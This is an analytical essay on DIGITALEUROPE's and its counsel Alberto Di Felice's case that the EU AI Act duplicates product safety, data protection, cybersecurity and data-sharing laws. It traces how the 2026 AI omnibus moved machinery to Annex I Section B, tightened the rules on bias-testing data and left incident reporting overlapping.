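# Alberto Di Felice and DIGITALEUROPE on the AI Act's compliance burden and its overlap with other EU digital laws

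## Alberto Di Felice, DIGITALEUROPE and the laws in dispute

DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association for technology and industrial companies, accepts that each of the European Union's digital laws may be defensible alone, but argues that their combined cost to firms outweighs the protection they give people. Its argument centres on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which grades a company's duties by risk. Other EU laws cover product safety, personal data, cybersecurity and data sharing, and a single product can fall under several of them at once.

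Part of this diagnosis has support outside industry. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found that each of the main digital laws is well targeted but that their interplay creates significant complexity. DIGITALEUROPE goes further. On its campaign site, *Digital Omnibus*, it blames the costs of the data, privacy and cybersecurity rules for driving investment and talent out of Europe "without delivering proportionate protection", and it makes a similar complaint in its papers on the AI Act. But the laws may be complex in combination and still provide enough protection to justify that complexity.

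The association does not ask for repeal either. In *AI Act trilogues* (2023), written while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the text, DIGITALEUROPE said it strongly supported the Act's overall objectives and its focus on high-risk uses. It objected to "double regulation" and wanted the authorities and procedures that already policed product safety to handle AI as well.

### Di Felice and his employer

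Alberto Di Felice is DIGITALEUROPE's Policy and Legal Counsel. According to an undated *Speaker profile*, he has degrees in law and European studies from the Italian universities of Teramo and Trento, and a master's in diplomacy from an institute in Milan. He spent seven years at Qualcomm, the American mobile technology company, working on EU policy for privacy, telecoms, connected cars and mobile health, and joined DIGITALEUROPE in February 2018. *Alberto Di Felice*, a profile from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists him as Senior Policy Manager in charge of the infrastructure, privacy and security teams. He later became head of the association's work on AI, data policy, privacy and cybersecurity.

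As counsel, he works across all the policy teams, analyses new legislation and is responsible for the quality of every policy paper the association publishes. He is also its data protection and antitrust compliance officer, so he has to apply some EU rules in-house as well as lobby on them. The latest confirmed date for him as counsel is 16 February 2026, when DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) listed him as a contact under that title.

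Very little of the argument is on record in Di Felice's own words. Hardly any press quotations or signed articles carry his name, and most of his public appearances are recorded only by title. *Alberto Di Felice, CIPP/E*, his page at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists two panels on the AI Act at the association's European congresses of 2022 and 2023, and a Brussels meeting in November 2023 that compared AI regulation in the EU, the UK, the US and China. *Alberto Di Felice*, a page from the French geopolitical research group GEG, connects him with a seminar on whether Europe can take back control over the big American platforms.

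In October 2022 he also gave a talk on the Data Act, then an eight-month-old proposal, at a workshop of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Madiega (2022) explained in *The Data act*, written for the European Parliament that same month, that the Commission wanted common rules on data access so that consumers and businesses could obtain information held by others.

His name appears more often in the contact list at the end of the association's papers. He is listed first of three in the October 2023 paper on the AI Act. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (June 2025), which sets out its main recommendations on the Act, he is listed third, after two colleagues who run its AI policy. Being listed as a contact is weak evidence of authorship. Given his job, he presumably read and corrected these papers, but they state the position of the association's members, and the claims in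 them are DIGITALEUROPE's.

Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the Director General, speaks for the association in public. When lawmakers agreed on the Data Act in June 2023, she said in DIGITALEUROPE's *Data Act agreement* (2023) that it would force industry to give up hard-earned data; Di Felice was the press contact. After the political deal on the AI Act that December, she predicted in DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) that firms would spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on AI engineers. She worried most about small software companies with no experience of product legislation. In an October 2026 interview, Tech.eu's *DIGITALEUROPE* (2026), she argued that Europe's technology ambitions depend on investment, procurement and adoption as well as regulation.

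DIGITALEUROPE says it represents more than 56,000 businesses, up from the 45,000 it gave in mid-2025. Its members are 45 national trade associations and 137 companies, which it describes as among the world's largest in IT, telecoms and consumer electronics. Nearly all the other businesses, including most of the small firms, must therefore belong through a national association.

DIGITALEUROPE (2026) announced in July that its board is also split between companies and national associations, with ten seats each. Peter Weckesser of Schneider Electric is president, and Cisco, SAP, Siemens, Nokia, Ericsson and Philips are among the other companies with seats. None of the ten companies is a small firm. Google and Intel had seats until their representatives stepped down in June 2025 (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025).

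Large manufacturers help set DIGITALEUROPE's priorities, which is relevant to how its appeals to small business are read. The association is right to say that a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a company of twenty people than for Siemens. But a manufacturer with hundreds of products under a dozen laws stands to save far more in total from the same reform.

### How the AI Act works

The Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and those bans have applied since February 2025. High-risk systems are allowed but must meet the Act's strictest requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is used in an area listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that a law listed in Annex I already regulates,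 but under Article 6 only if that law requires an outside body to check the product. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, keep logs, make human oversight possible and test for accuracy and security. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have fewer duties.

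Some lower-risk systems have only transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content. Most everyday software, such as spam filters, has almost no duties. General-purpose models, the large models that other companies build on, have had separate rules since August 2025.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from high-risk status if it does only a narrow or preparatory task or has no material effect on a decision. The provider has to document why it thinks the exemption applies. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it also had to register the system in an EU database. DIGITALEUROPE objected that listing harmless systems in a database built for high-risk AI would make them look dangerous.

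#### The two halves of Annex I

Annex I lists sectoral laws, which are EU safety laws that each cover one kind of product. In the 2024 text, Section A includes the laws on machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. A company that makes one of these products must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly, alongside the law it already follows. Section B includes the laws on motor vehicles and aircraft. A carmaker does not have to apply the high-risk requirements until the Commission has written them into the vehicle rules, and can then deal with AI through the approval procedure it already uses. DIGITALEUROPE would like to merge the two sections and treat every product in the annex the way the Act treats cars.

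#### Standards and checks

The Act's requirements are general. For example, it calls for an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify what that level is for a given machine. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are meant to supply this detail. A firm that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but a firm that proves compliance by other means has to make the whole case itself, which is why DIGITALEUROPE calls standards the preferred route for most companies, especially small ones.

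A committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting the standards for AI, and it missed its official target of August 2025. According to figures DIGITALEUROPE took from the committee's working group, as of November 2025 only a limited number were expected to be ready by mid-2026, and several were not expected until late 2026 or 2027. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026. DIGITALEUROPE's most concrete argument for delay was that these duties would start before all the standards were ready. The Commission addressed this problem in the AI omnibus, the amending law it proposed in November 2025.

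Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the law before anyone sells it. For many products the maker does the check itself, but riskier ones need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for the work. The AI Act uses both methods. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems do their own assessment, with biometric systems the main exception. An AI system inside a Section A product goes through the procedure in that product's own law, with the AI requirements added. A provider whose system passes signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark found on toys and kettles. Machine builders have done this for decades, but it is new to many software companies, which is what Bonefeld-Dahl had in mind in 2023.

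### The neighbouring laws

Four other laws recur in the dispute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the handling of personal data and requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when that handling is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires makers of products with digital elements to design them securely, fix vulnerabilities and report those that attackers exploit. The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate and makes it easier to switch between cloud services. NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents.

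The Commission has already conceded that the EU's digital laws need revision. In November 2025 it proposed two amending laws, the AI omnibus and a second regulation on data and incident reporting. *Digital Omnibus*, by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, describes them as one package. Lawmakers reached a political agreement on the AI omnibus in early May 2026 and adopted it in the middle of the year. The second regulation, known as the data and cyber omnibus, was still under negotiation in June, according to the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026). The Parliament has meanwhile continued to commission research, including *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), which set out to identify where the digital laws may overlap.

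### What "overlap" can mean

People who complain that these laws overlap may have any of three different problems in mind, and they call for different remedies.

One is duplication, where a firm does the same task twice. A bank that uses a high-risk system to score loan applicants may have to write a DPIA under the GDPR and then a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE acknowledges that a DPIA examines the processing of personal data while a FRIA examines the effects of the whole system, but it maintains that in practice they cover much of the same ground. To the extent that they do, a single form could serve for both without any loss to the public.

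Contradiction, where one law forbids what another requires, is rarer and more serious. The AI Act allows providers to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in a system, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. DIGITALEUROPE warns that a sectoral law may oblige the same company to keep such records for an audit, but it cites no company in this position. If two laws do conflict, a company cannot resolve the conflict with more paperwork, and lawmakers or the courts have to decide which duty takes precedence.

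Another problem is accumulation, in which different duties add up. For example, the maker of an industrial robot that uses AI to stop when a worker comes too close has to show that the machine is safe and hard to hack, that the factory can obtain the data it produces and, under the 2024 text of the AI Act, that the AI component is accurate and open to human oversight. These duties don't repeat or conflict with one another, but together they are a lot of work. Bonefeld-Dahl complained about accumulation in DIGITALEUROPE's statement of December 2023, which said the AI Act's requirements would come "on top of other sweeping new laws like the Data Act". Better drafting will not solve this problem. Lawmakers can reduce the work only by removing or weakening a duty, and then somebody has to show that the protection it gave was not worth the cost.

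## Whether machinery and medical devices need the AI Act on top of product safety law

DIGITALEUROPE objects most strongly to duplication for products that EU safety law already regulates. In June 2025 it proposed moving every law in Section A of Annex I into Section B. Its *Q&A* (2026), dated 9 April, answered ten criticisms of the proposal.

DIGITALEUROPE argues that sectoral law already covers these products thoroughly, so applying the AI Act alongside it gives manufacturers a second set of standards and checks. It says there are too few notified bodies to carry out the extra checks, and that Section B would bring in the same AI requirements without disrupting procedures that already work. Some evidence supports the complaints about standards and notified bodies. The claim that Section B would protect people equally well is weaker, because it depends on a deadline that DIGITALEUROPE did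 not ask for.

### What product safety law covers

Under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), the manufacturer of a device must manage risks, run a quality management system, evaluate the device clinically and monitor it after sale. The new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the regulation addresses software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI. Two entries in its Annex I, which IBF Solutions identifies as the AI provisions, cover safety functions that rely on machine learning. An outside body must check these functions.

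The AI Act targets a more specific set of faults. The preamble to the AI omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. It says the Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", but a few paragraphs later it says the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act "might lead to overlaps", so it supports both sides of the argument.

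TÜV AI.Lab, a venture of the German TÜV inspection companies, found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contain no AI-specific requirements, and argued that moving them to Section B would amount to an exemption. DIGITALEUROPE does not dispute the count, but replies that TÜV AI.Lab described current law, whereas the merger would add AI requirements to the product laws. With that reply, DIGITALEUROPE answers the charge of permanent exemption but also concedes that most sectoral law does not yet deal with AI as such. It therefore overstated its case in June 2025 when it called the existing rules comprehensive.

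Safety law can catch some bias. A pedestrian detector that misses people in wheelchairs is dangerous as well as unfair, and so is a scan reader that performs worse on women. A competent safety assessment should find both faults. But the AI Act also sets out how providers should examine their training data for bias, and it protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A system that treats people unequally or invades their privacy without injuring anyone could pass a test that covers only safety.

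The consumer organisation BEUC, the doctors' committee CPME and the hospital federation HOPE warned that patients and consumers would face greater risk if the Act no longer covered devices, toys and smartwatches. DIGITALEUROPE answered that the merger excludes no product, and that a separate AI process for medical devices adds cost without improving safety. Its answer is sound only if the revised sectoral laws carry over everything in the Act, including the parts on data and rights that they lack today.

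### One procedure, two sets of requirements

In its Q&A, DIGITALEUROPE says that companies making robots or medical devices with AI have to put each product through two conformity assessments, which "cannot be merged into one". This misdescribes the 2024 Act, because Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the sectoral assessment. Article 8(2) also lets providers include their AI testing and documentation in the files they already keep for the sectoral law.

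DIGITALEUROPE acknowledges all this later in the same document, where it replies to the argument of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, that these provisions make the merger unnecessary. There it makes the narrower claim that the integrated procedure saves administrative steps but leaves the duplicated requirements in place. This is much easier to defend, because a maker goes through one procedure but has to satisfy two sets of requirements in it. "Double assessment" is literally accurate only if the maker cannot find a notified body qualified under both laws and has to hire two.

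Some of the mismatches between the two sets of rules are real. Under the AI Act, a provider must reassess a system after a "substantial modification", while the MDR uses the term "significant change", and the same software update could count as one but not the other. DIGITALEUROPE also argues that a maker cannot both reduce risk as far as technically feasible, as the AI Act requires, and accept a risk that the clinical benefit justifies, as the MDR allows. That conflict looks exaggerated, since Article 9 of the AI Act also allows residual risk that the provider judges acceptable.

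The rule on self-assessment has larger consequences. Some product laws let a maker check its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Article 43(3) allows this for a product with high-risk AI only if the maker has also followed harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, covering all the AI requirements. Until those exist, a company that has always certified its own products has to pay an outside body. DIGITALEUROPE expects even the finished AI standards to cover only part of the Act's requirements, so the problem would last well beyond the first few years.

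### Who would do the checking

Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek designation under the AI Act, according to a count by their association, TEAM-NB, that DIGITALEUROPE cited in June 2025. The count reflects intentions from a year before the duties were postponed. It does not cover machinery or account for the size of each body. Still, TEAM-NB warned of a shortage, and the sector has had one before. DIGITALEUROPE says that when the MDR replaced the older directives, certification times rose from 9–12 months to 12–24 months and costs rose by 260%.

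BSI (2026), a certification group that is itself a notified body, agrees that capacity is a problem but wants Annex I unchanged. It argues that the merger would shrink the role of standards and notified bodies and make the rules depend on future amendments for each sector. DIGITALEUROPE replies that the certifiers are defending a steady supply of mandatory checks. They do have that interest, just as DIGITALEUROPE's members have an interest in fewer checks. BSI's more technical point, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that authorities approved MDR bodies for their skill in assessing medical devices, and assessing training data is a different skill.

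To relieve the shortage, the omnibus lets a body designated under a Section A law assess AI systems in products covered by that law if the authorities have already examined the body's independence and the competence of its staff. The body must still apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this power lasts 18 months. If so, it expires about six months before the duties for these products begin, and will mainly help makers who certify early.

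Notified bodies can also apply for both designations at once, but only where the sectoral law provides for a single application. BSI pointed out during the negotiations that the MDR does not, so this option is unavailable for medical devices, the sector where DIGITALEUROPE has documented the bottleneck.

### Protection before the sectoral law changes

Section B works only once the product law has been updated. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, predicted a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. The German trade union confederation DGB warned that people who work alongside machines would lose the Act's protection. Thirty-two organisations, including BEUC and the digital rights group EDRi, made a similar case in an open letter of 7 April 2026.

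DIGITALEUROPE replied that the critics had assumed twelve new laws would have to go through Parliament and the Council. Under the merger, the Commission would use delegated acts, secondary rules it can adopt itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. It said the omnibus was going to delay the duties for all Annex I products anyway, so any further wait would be "negligible".

Delegated acts are faster, but DIGITALEUROPE did not propose a deadline for the Commission to adopt them in either paper. In its June 2025 paper, it asked lawmakers to "allow" the Commission to introduce AI requirements "when necessary", which is much weaker than the Q&A's assurance that all high-risk obligations would remain. It also asked that no sectoral rule go beyond the AI Act, but did not ask for a minimum level of requirements.

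The association's favourite precedent is car regulation. It says nobody claims that the EU regulates AI in vehicles inconsistently because they are in Section B. But a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a model, while many machine builders certify their own products, so a gap in the written rules matters more for machines. Critics also objected that Section B was not designed for laws of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for CE-marked products. DIGITALEUROPE answered that Section B already includes one such law, on marine equipment, but in the same answer it listed marine equipment among the regimes that do not follow the template.

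### Tying deadlines to standards

DIGITALEUROPE also wanted each high-risk requirement to apply only 12 months after publication of the relevant harmonised standard. In its example, if a standard became available on 2 July 2026, the matching requirement would apply from 2 July 2027. Companies would use the year to adapt their systems and train staff. DIGITALEUROPE pointed to the MDR, which lawmakers postponed from May 2020 to May 2021 and then amended repeatedly to give manufacturers more time. An automatic rule would avoid such emergency delays.

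BSI opposed any link of this kind, including the one in the Commission's omnibus proposal. It argued that standards are voluntary and often late, that notified bodies will not invest in AI expertise without a fixed date to plan for, and that users go without the safeguards in the meantime.

DIGITALEUROPE also asked lawmakers to delete the Commission's power to issue common specifications, the technical rules it can adopt when a harmonised standard is late or inadequate, which makes the proposal harder to accept. With both changes, a requirement would never have applied if its standard never appeared, and the Commission could not have issued specifications in its place. Industry helps to write the standards, so companies would have had some influence over when their duties began.

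Lawmakers set fixed dates, moving the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. To give companies the 12 months that DIGITALEUROPE wanted, the standards would have had to appear by 2 December 2026 for Annex III systems, and must appear by 2 August 2027 for products. The drafting committee expected several standards only in late 2026 or 2027, so some providers of Annex III systems will probably have less than a year. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission to be more open about the drafting process.

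### What lawmakers adopted

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued on 19 November, started the AI omnibus but did not include the merger. A month later, in a separate proposal to revise medical-device law, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, which undercut the AI Office's argument that the existing provisions were enough. Parliament went further on 26 March 2026 and voted to move all of Section A to Section B (IPN, *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*).

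National governments were less supportive. Faced with the objection that most of them were neutral or opposed, DIGITALEUROPE could point only to openness in some economy ministries, including those of France, Italy and Poland. According to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, the overlap with sectoral law was a main focus of the final night of talks. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that negotiators announced a deal on 7 May after nine hours.

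Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the law entered into force on 27 July.

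Of the twelve laws in Section A, only the Machinery Regulation moved to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to it through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's core high-risk requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, and must provide a consistent level of protection. DIGITALEUROPE's proposal included no such minimum requirements or deadline.

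The machinery makers had not wanted the move on those terms. During the talks, their German association, VDMA, complained that "complicated new provisions" had burdened it, and said it would rather keep the original Act than accept a halfway solution. VDMA specifically opposed added wording on essential health and safety requirements. The final law contains such wording, and without it the unions' objection would be very hard to answer.

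The unions are still unhappy. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, objects that the safeguards no longer apply automatically. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describe a two-year limbo for machinery. Most of that limbo comes from the general postponement, because the AI duties would not have applied before August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

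Section A duties start on the date in the law whatever the Commission does, but if the Commission misses its deadline under Section B, only the ordinary machinery rules would apply. The list of what the delegated acts must reflect also omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for deployers, such as a company that runs a warehouse.

For the laws that stayed in Section A, the omnibus reduces overlap more selectively. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where AI Act requirements may be limited because a product law gives equivalent or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. This provides the mechanism for removing overlaps that DIGITALEUROPE said Article 43(3) lacked. It will also produce the first official comparison of the individual requirements, which will show how much they duplicate each other. Guidelines on combining the AI Act's procedures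 with sectoral ones are due by 1 August 2027. Lawyers at Osborne Clarke warn in the firm's *Digital Regulation* that companies with long development cycles have to plan around the uncertainty until these texts exist.

DIGITALEUROPE called the result a major win for manufacturers, who would "no longer face double conformity assessment", and put the saving for a typical small firm at up to €600,000 in the first year. It regretted that medical devices had stayed in Section A. IndustriAll Europe had asked whether the Commission had any evidence that keeping machinery in Section A was a disproportionate burden, and whether it had assessed the effect on worker safety.

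### A forklift and a scan reader

Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift with an AI system that detects people and applies the emergency brake. Machinery law requires an outside body to check safety functions based on machine learning. For a forklift that needs such a check, the AI Act's 2024 text would have applied its high-risk requirements directly from August 2027, within a single assessment under machinery law. Now the maker has to meet the Machinery Regulation from January 2027, and AI requirements will be added to that regulation by August 2028. Until the standards bodies produce AI standards for machinery, the maker can use those written for the AI Act.

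The concern in Social Europe was that a narrower definition of "safety component" might exclude such a brake. The adopted definition covers it on two grounds, because the brake's purpose is to prevent injury and its failure would endanger people. Lawmakers did not adopt VDMA's proposal to exclude components that the machine needs to function. AI that only plans efficient routes for the forklift is outside the definition unless its failure would put someone at risk.

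AI software that looks for tumours in scans and needs a notified body's approval under the MDR was in Section A before the omnibus and is still there. From August 2028, instead of August 2027, its maker must meet the AI requirements as part of the MDR assessment. The notified body can examine the data used to train and test the software, a power that the Commission had proposed to remove and BSI had asked lawmakers to keep. A maker that puts the first unit on the market before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

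As of December 2026 medical devices remain in Section A, but they may still follow machinery out of it. The Commission published its medical-device proposal, COM(2025) 1023, on 16 December 2025. RAPS reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee has approved a version that largely retains the proposal. The text was still open to change in September 2026, when Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, expected the chance to shape it to close that autumn.

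## Where the AI Act meets the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act

The GDPR, the CRA, NIS2 and the Data Act apply across industries, so lawmakers cannot deal with their overlap with the AI Act by moving products from one list to another, as they did with machinery. DIGITALEUROPE set out its complaints about these laws on 4 June 2025 in three papers, on AI, cybersecurity and data, all of which list Di Felice as a contact. It added to them in its February 2026 response to the Commission's data and cyber omnibus. Some of the duplication it describes is real, especially in incident reporting. Its one worked example of a contradiction between the AI Act and the GDPR was mainly a case of legal uncertainty, and most of its objections to the Data Act are not about overlap.

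### Two impact assessments

DIGITALEUROPE wants lawmakers to replace the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) with the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Its June 2025 paper on AI incorrectly says that "providers" of high-risk systems must carry out a FRIA. Article 27 of the AI Act puts the duty on deployers, and only on some of them: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A footnote in the same paper describes roughly these groups. A company that only sells a high-risk system doesn't have to carry out a FRIA, and neither does an ordinary private employer that buys one to sort job applications.

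The DPIA applies to far more organisations, and "high risk" means something different in each law. Graux and colleagues explain that under the GDPR it is a judgement about the circumstances, while under the AI Act it is a fixed legal category, so a system can be high-risk under one and not the other.

In its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a bank that scores loan applicants describes how it uses personal data, shows that the use is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and sets out safeguards. In its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), it describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and how the bank will handle failures and complaints. The sections on risks and safeguards will be much the same in both documents.

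Article 27(4) already reduces this duplication. Where a DPIA covers something the FRIA requires, the FRIA only has to complement the DPIA, so the bank can write one document and add the missing parts. DIGITALEUROPE concedes in a footnote that the Act allows this, but wants the DPIA alone to be enough. It would also abolish the duty to send the result to the authorities, which the GDPR requires for a DPIA only if a high risk remains. Its proposal would therefore remove some of the FRIA's questions and some supervision, as well as the repeated work.

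Graux and colleagues recommend a milder remedy. The European data protection authorities and the AI Office would publish joint guidance and standard templates, and supervisors would recognise each other's assessments. That would avoid most of the repeated work and keep the extra questions. They also raise a problem that abolishing the FRIA would not solve. If a provider updates a recruitment tool that a public employer already uses, neither law makes clear whether the employer must redo its assessments, and the employer may not understand what has changed.

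Any estimate of how much work the two assessments will duplicate is still a forecast, because the FRIA duty doesn't begin until December 2027, along with the other duties for Annex III systems.

### The recruitment tool

DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief*, a summary of its 2025 demands, describes a conflict between the AI Act and the GDPR. A European IT consultancy had developed an AI tool to help a government agency screen job applicants more fairly. Recruitment tools are high-risk under the AI Act, so the consultancy had to test the tool for bias, which required data such as the applicants' ethnicity. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the GDPR allowed the use of this data only with each candidate's explicit consent, which was impractical to obtain, so the company could not comply with both laws. The heading of the case describes the project as on hold, but according to the text the company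 had to abandon it. DIGITALEUROPE names neither the company nor the agency.

Explicit consent is one of several exceptions to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data. DIGITALEUROPE's own AI paper described Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which permits the use of such data to counter bias, as another exception. If that is right, the consultancy faced no contradiction.

It may still have had a problem. Graux and colleagues argue that Article 10(5) did not create an independent legal basis under the GDPR. The AI Act's preamble points to the GDPR exception for "substantial public interest", but that exception works only if EU or national law sets out the conditions. In June 2025, Article 10 was also not due to apply for another 14 months. A cautious lawyer could reasonably have advised the consultancy to wait. But a bias test needs only a suitable sample, rather than data on every future applicant,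 so the company could have tried to recruit volunteers who consented.

In its AI paper, DIGITALEUROPE asked for much narrower changes than the case suggests. It wanted companies to be able to use sensitive data where "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary", and to keep the data after correcting a bias. The first change matters less than it seems, because a separate condition already rules out sensitive data wherever synthetic or anonymised data would do. The argument for the second is stronger. Bias can appear after release, for example because different people start to apply, and a provider that has deleted its test data cannot run the new version on the same sample as the old one. But if providers could keep the data for as long as they monitored a system, they would build up permanent stores of information on people's ethnicity and health that would be dangerous if leaked.

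The Commission proposed looser wording in the AI omnibus, but the EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they recommended that companies use sensitive data for this purpose only when strictly necessary, within a clearly defined scope and with robust safeguards. Lawmakers largely agreed, and Mondaq reports that their deal reinstated the strict standard.

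The result is a new Article 4a. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the article keeps "strictly necessary", limits re-use of the data, demands state-of-the-art security and still requires deletion once the provider has corrected the bias. DIGITALEUROPE lost on both points of wording. But the law firm DLA Piper describes the article as a specific legal basis, which Graux and colleagues had found missing. The permission now also extends to other AI systems and models. Graux and colleagues had noted that the old one did not cover generative AI. A company in the consultancy's position can now use ethnicity data to test its tool if it meets the conditions.

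In a second case in DIGITALEUROPE's brief, a healthcare company wanted to train a transcription tool on records of doctor-patient conversations, but found the GDPR's rules on health data too restrictive. DIGITALEUROPE itself says that the AI Act does not treat the tool as high-risk, so the case involves no overlap between the two laws.

Graux and colleagues describe something closer to a real conflict between the GDPR, which lets a person ask a company to erase their data, and the AI Act, which requires companies to keep logs that may contain it. The GDPR resolves this for the logs by exempting data that a company has a legal obligation to keep. Personal data that a model has absorbed in training is a harder problem, because the company may have no practical way to remove it. But that problem comes from the GDPR and the technology, and would exist without the AI Act.

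### One cybersecurity requirement, two procedures

Lawmakers foresaw the overlap between the CRA and the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI product that meets the CRA's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, if its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection Article 15 requires. The maker can cover both laws in a single declaration. Article 12 does not cover accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 also requires, although DIGITALEUROPE describes such a product as compliant with Article 15 as a whole.

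The maker still has to take the product through the AI Act's separate conformity assessment, although for products the CRA classes as important or critical, such as smart door locks, the CRA's stricter checks can apply to the cybersecurity part. DIGITALEUROPE wants compliance with either law, including its reporting duties, to be enough.

Taken literally, that goes too far. A camera can be very hard to hack and still fail to recognise people with dark skin, and a cybersecurity assessment would not test for that fault. The AI Act also does not replace the CRA's detailed duties to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale. If DIGITALEUROPE means only the cybersecurity requirement, Article 12 of the CRA already provides half of what it wants.

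Graux and colleagues find the link between the two laws fairly clear for simple products, but see problems with products assembled from several parts. A manufacturer that builds an AI component into its own device can assess the component and the device together. If it later sells the component separately, it may have to assess the component again under the AI Act.

The clearest duplication in DIGITALEUROPE's cybersecurity paper is between radio law and the CRA, and does not involve the AI Act. Makers of radio equipment have had to prove its cybersecurity under radio law since August 2025, and from December 2027 they must do so again under the CRA, with different documents and procedures. DIGITALEUROPE asks that, for three years, products that passed the radio-law check count as meeting the CRA's product requirements.

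### One attack, eight reports

Suppose a company makes connected lifts that use AI to detect people in the doorway. Criminals break into its update server, send out faulty software and copy tenants' contact details. A door then closes on a passenger and seriously injures her. The company has to report under four laws if it is large enough for NIS2 to apply and the attack happens after August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for lifts begin.

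| Law | Reason for the report | Recipient | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | Severe incident affecting the product's security | National cyber response team and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month |
| NIS2 | Serious disruption or damage | National cyber response team or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority | 15 days |

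That makes eight reports. The one-month deadlines run from the 72-hour notification. The AI Act's deadline is shortened to ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

DIGITALEUROPE proposes one template, one portal and one 72-hour deadline. Companies would report through the platform that ENISA manages for the CRA, which would forward each report to the right national authorities. Companies would still file a final report after a month where a law already requires one. In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE asked for the portal to cover the AI Act too, but a footnote excluded the Article 73 deadlines from the 72-hour proposal. The lift maker would then presumably file three reports: one within 72 hours for the CRA, NIS2 and the GDPR, one within 15 days under the AI Act, and a final one about a month later.

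Most of that saving requires no change to the deadlines. With a common form and portal, the company could meet all the present deadlines with four reports. Ending the 24-hour warning would save only one more report, and that warning clearly benefits the public, because other building owners may be about to install the same faulty update.

DIGITALEUROPE argues that companies know too little after 24 hours and so send speculative or incomplete information. It adds in its February paper that the warnings take staff away from containing the attack and swamp authorities with reports they cannot use. Companies could still report earlier if they wished. The concerns are reasonable, but DIGITALEUROPE gives no figures on how many early warnings prove useless. It also wants the clock to start only once a company has confirmed an incident. By its own account, guidance on the GDPR and the Commission's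 rules under NIS2 already allow a short investigation first.

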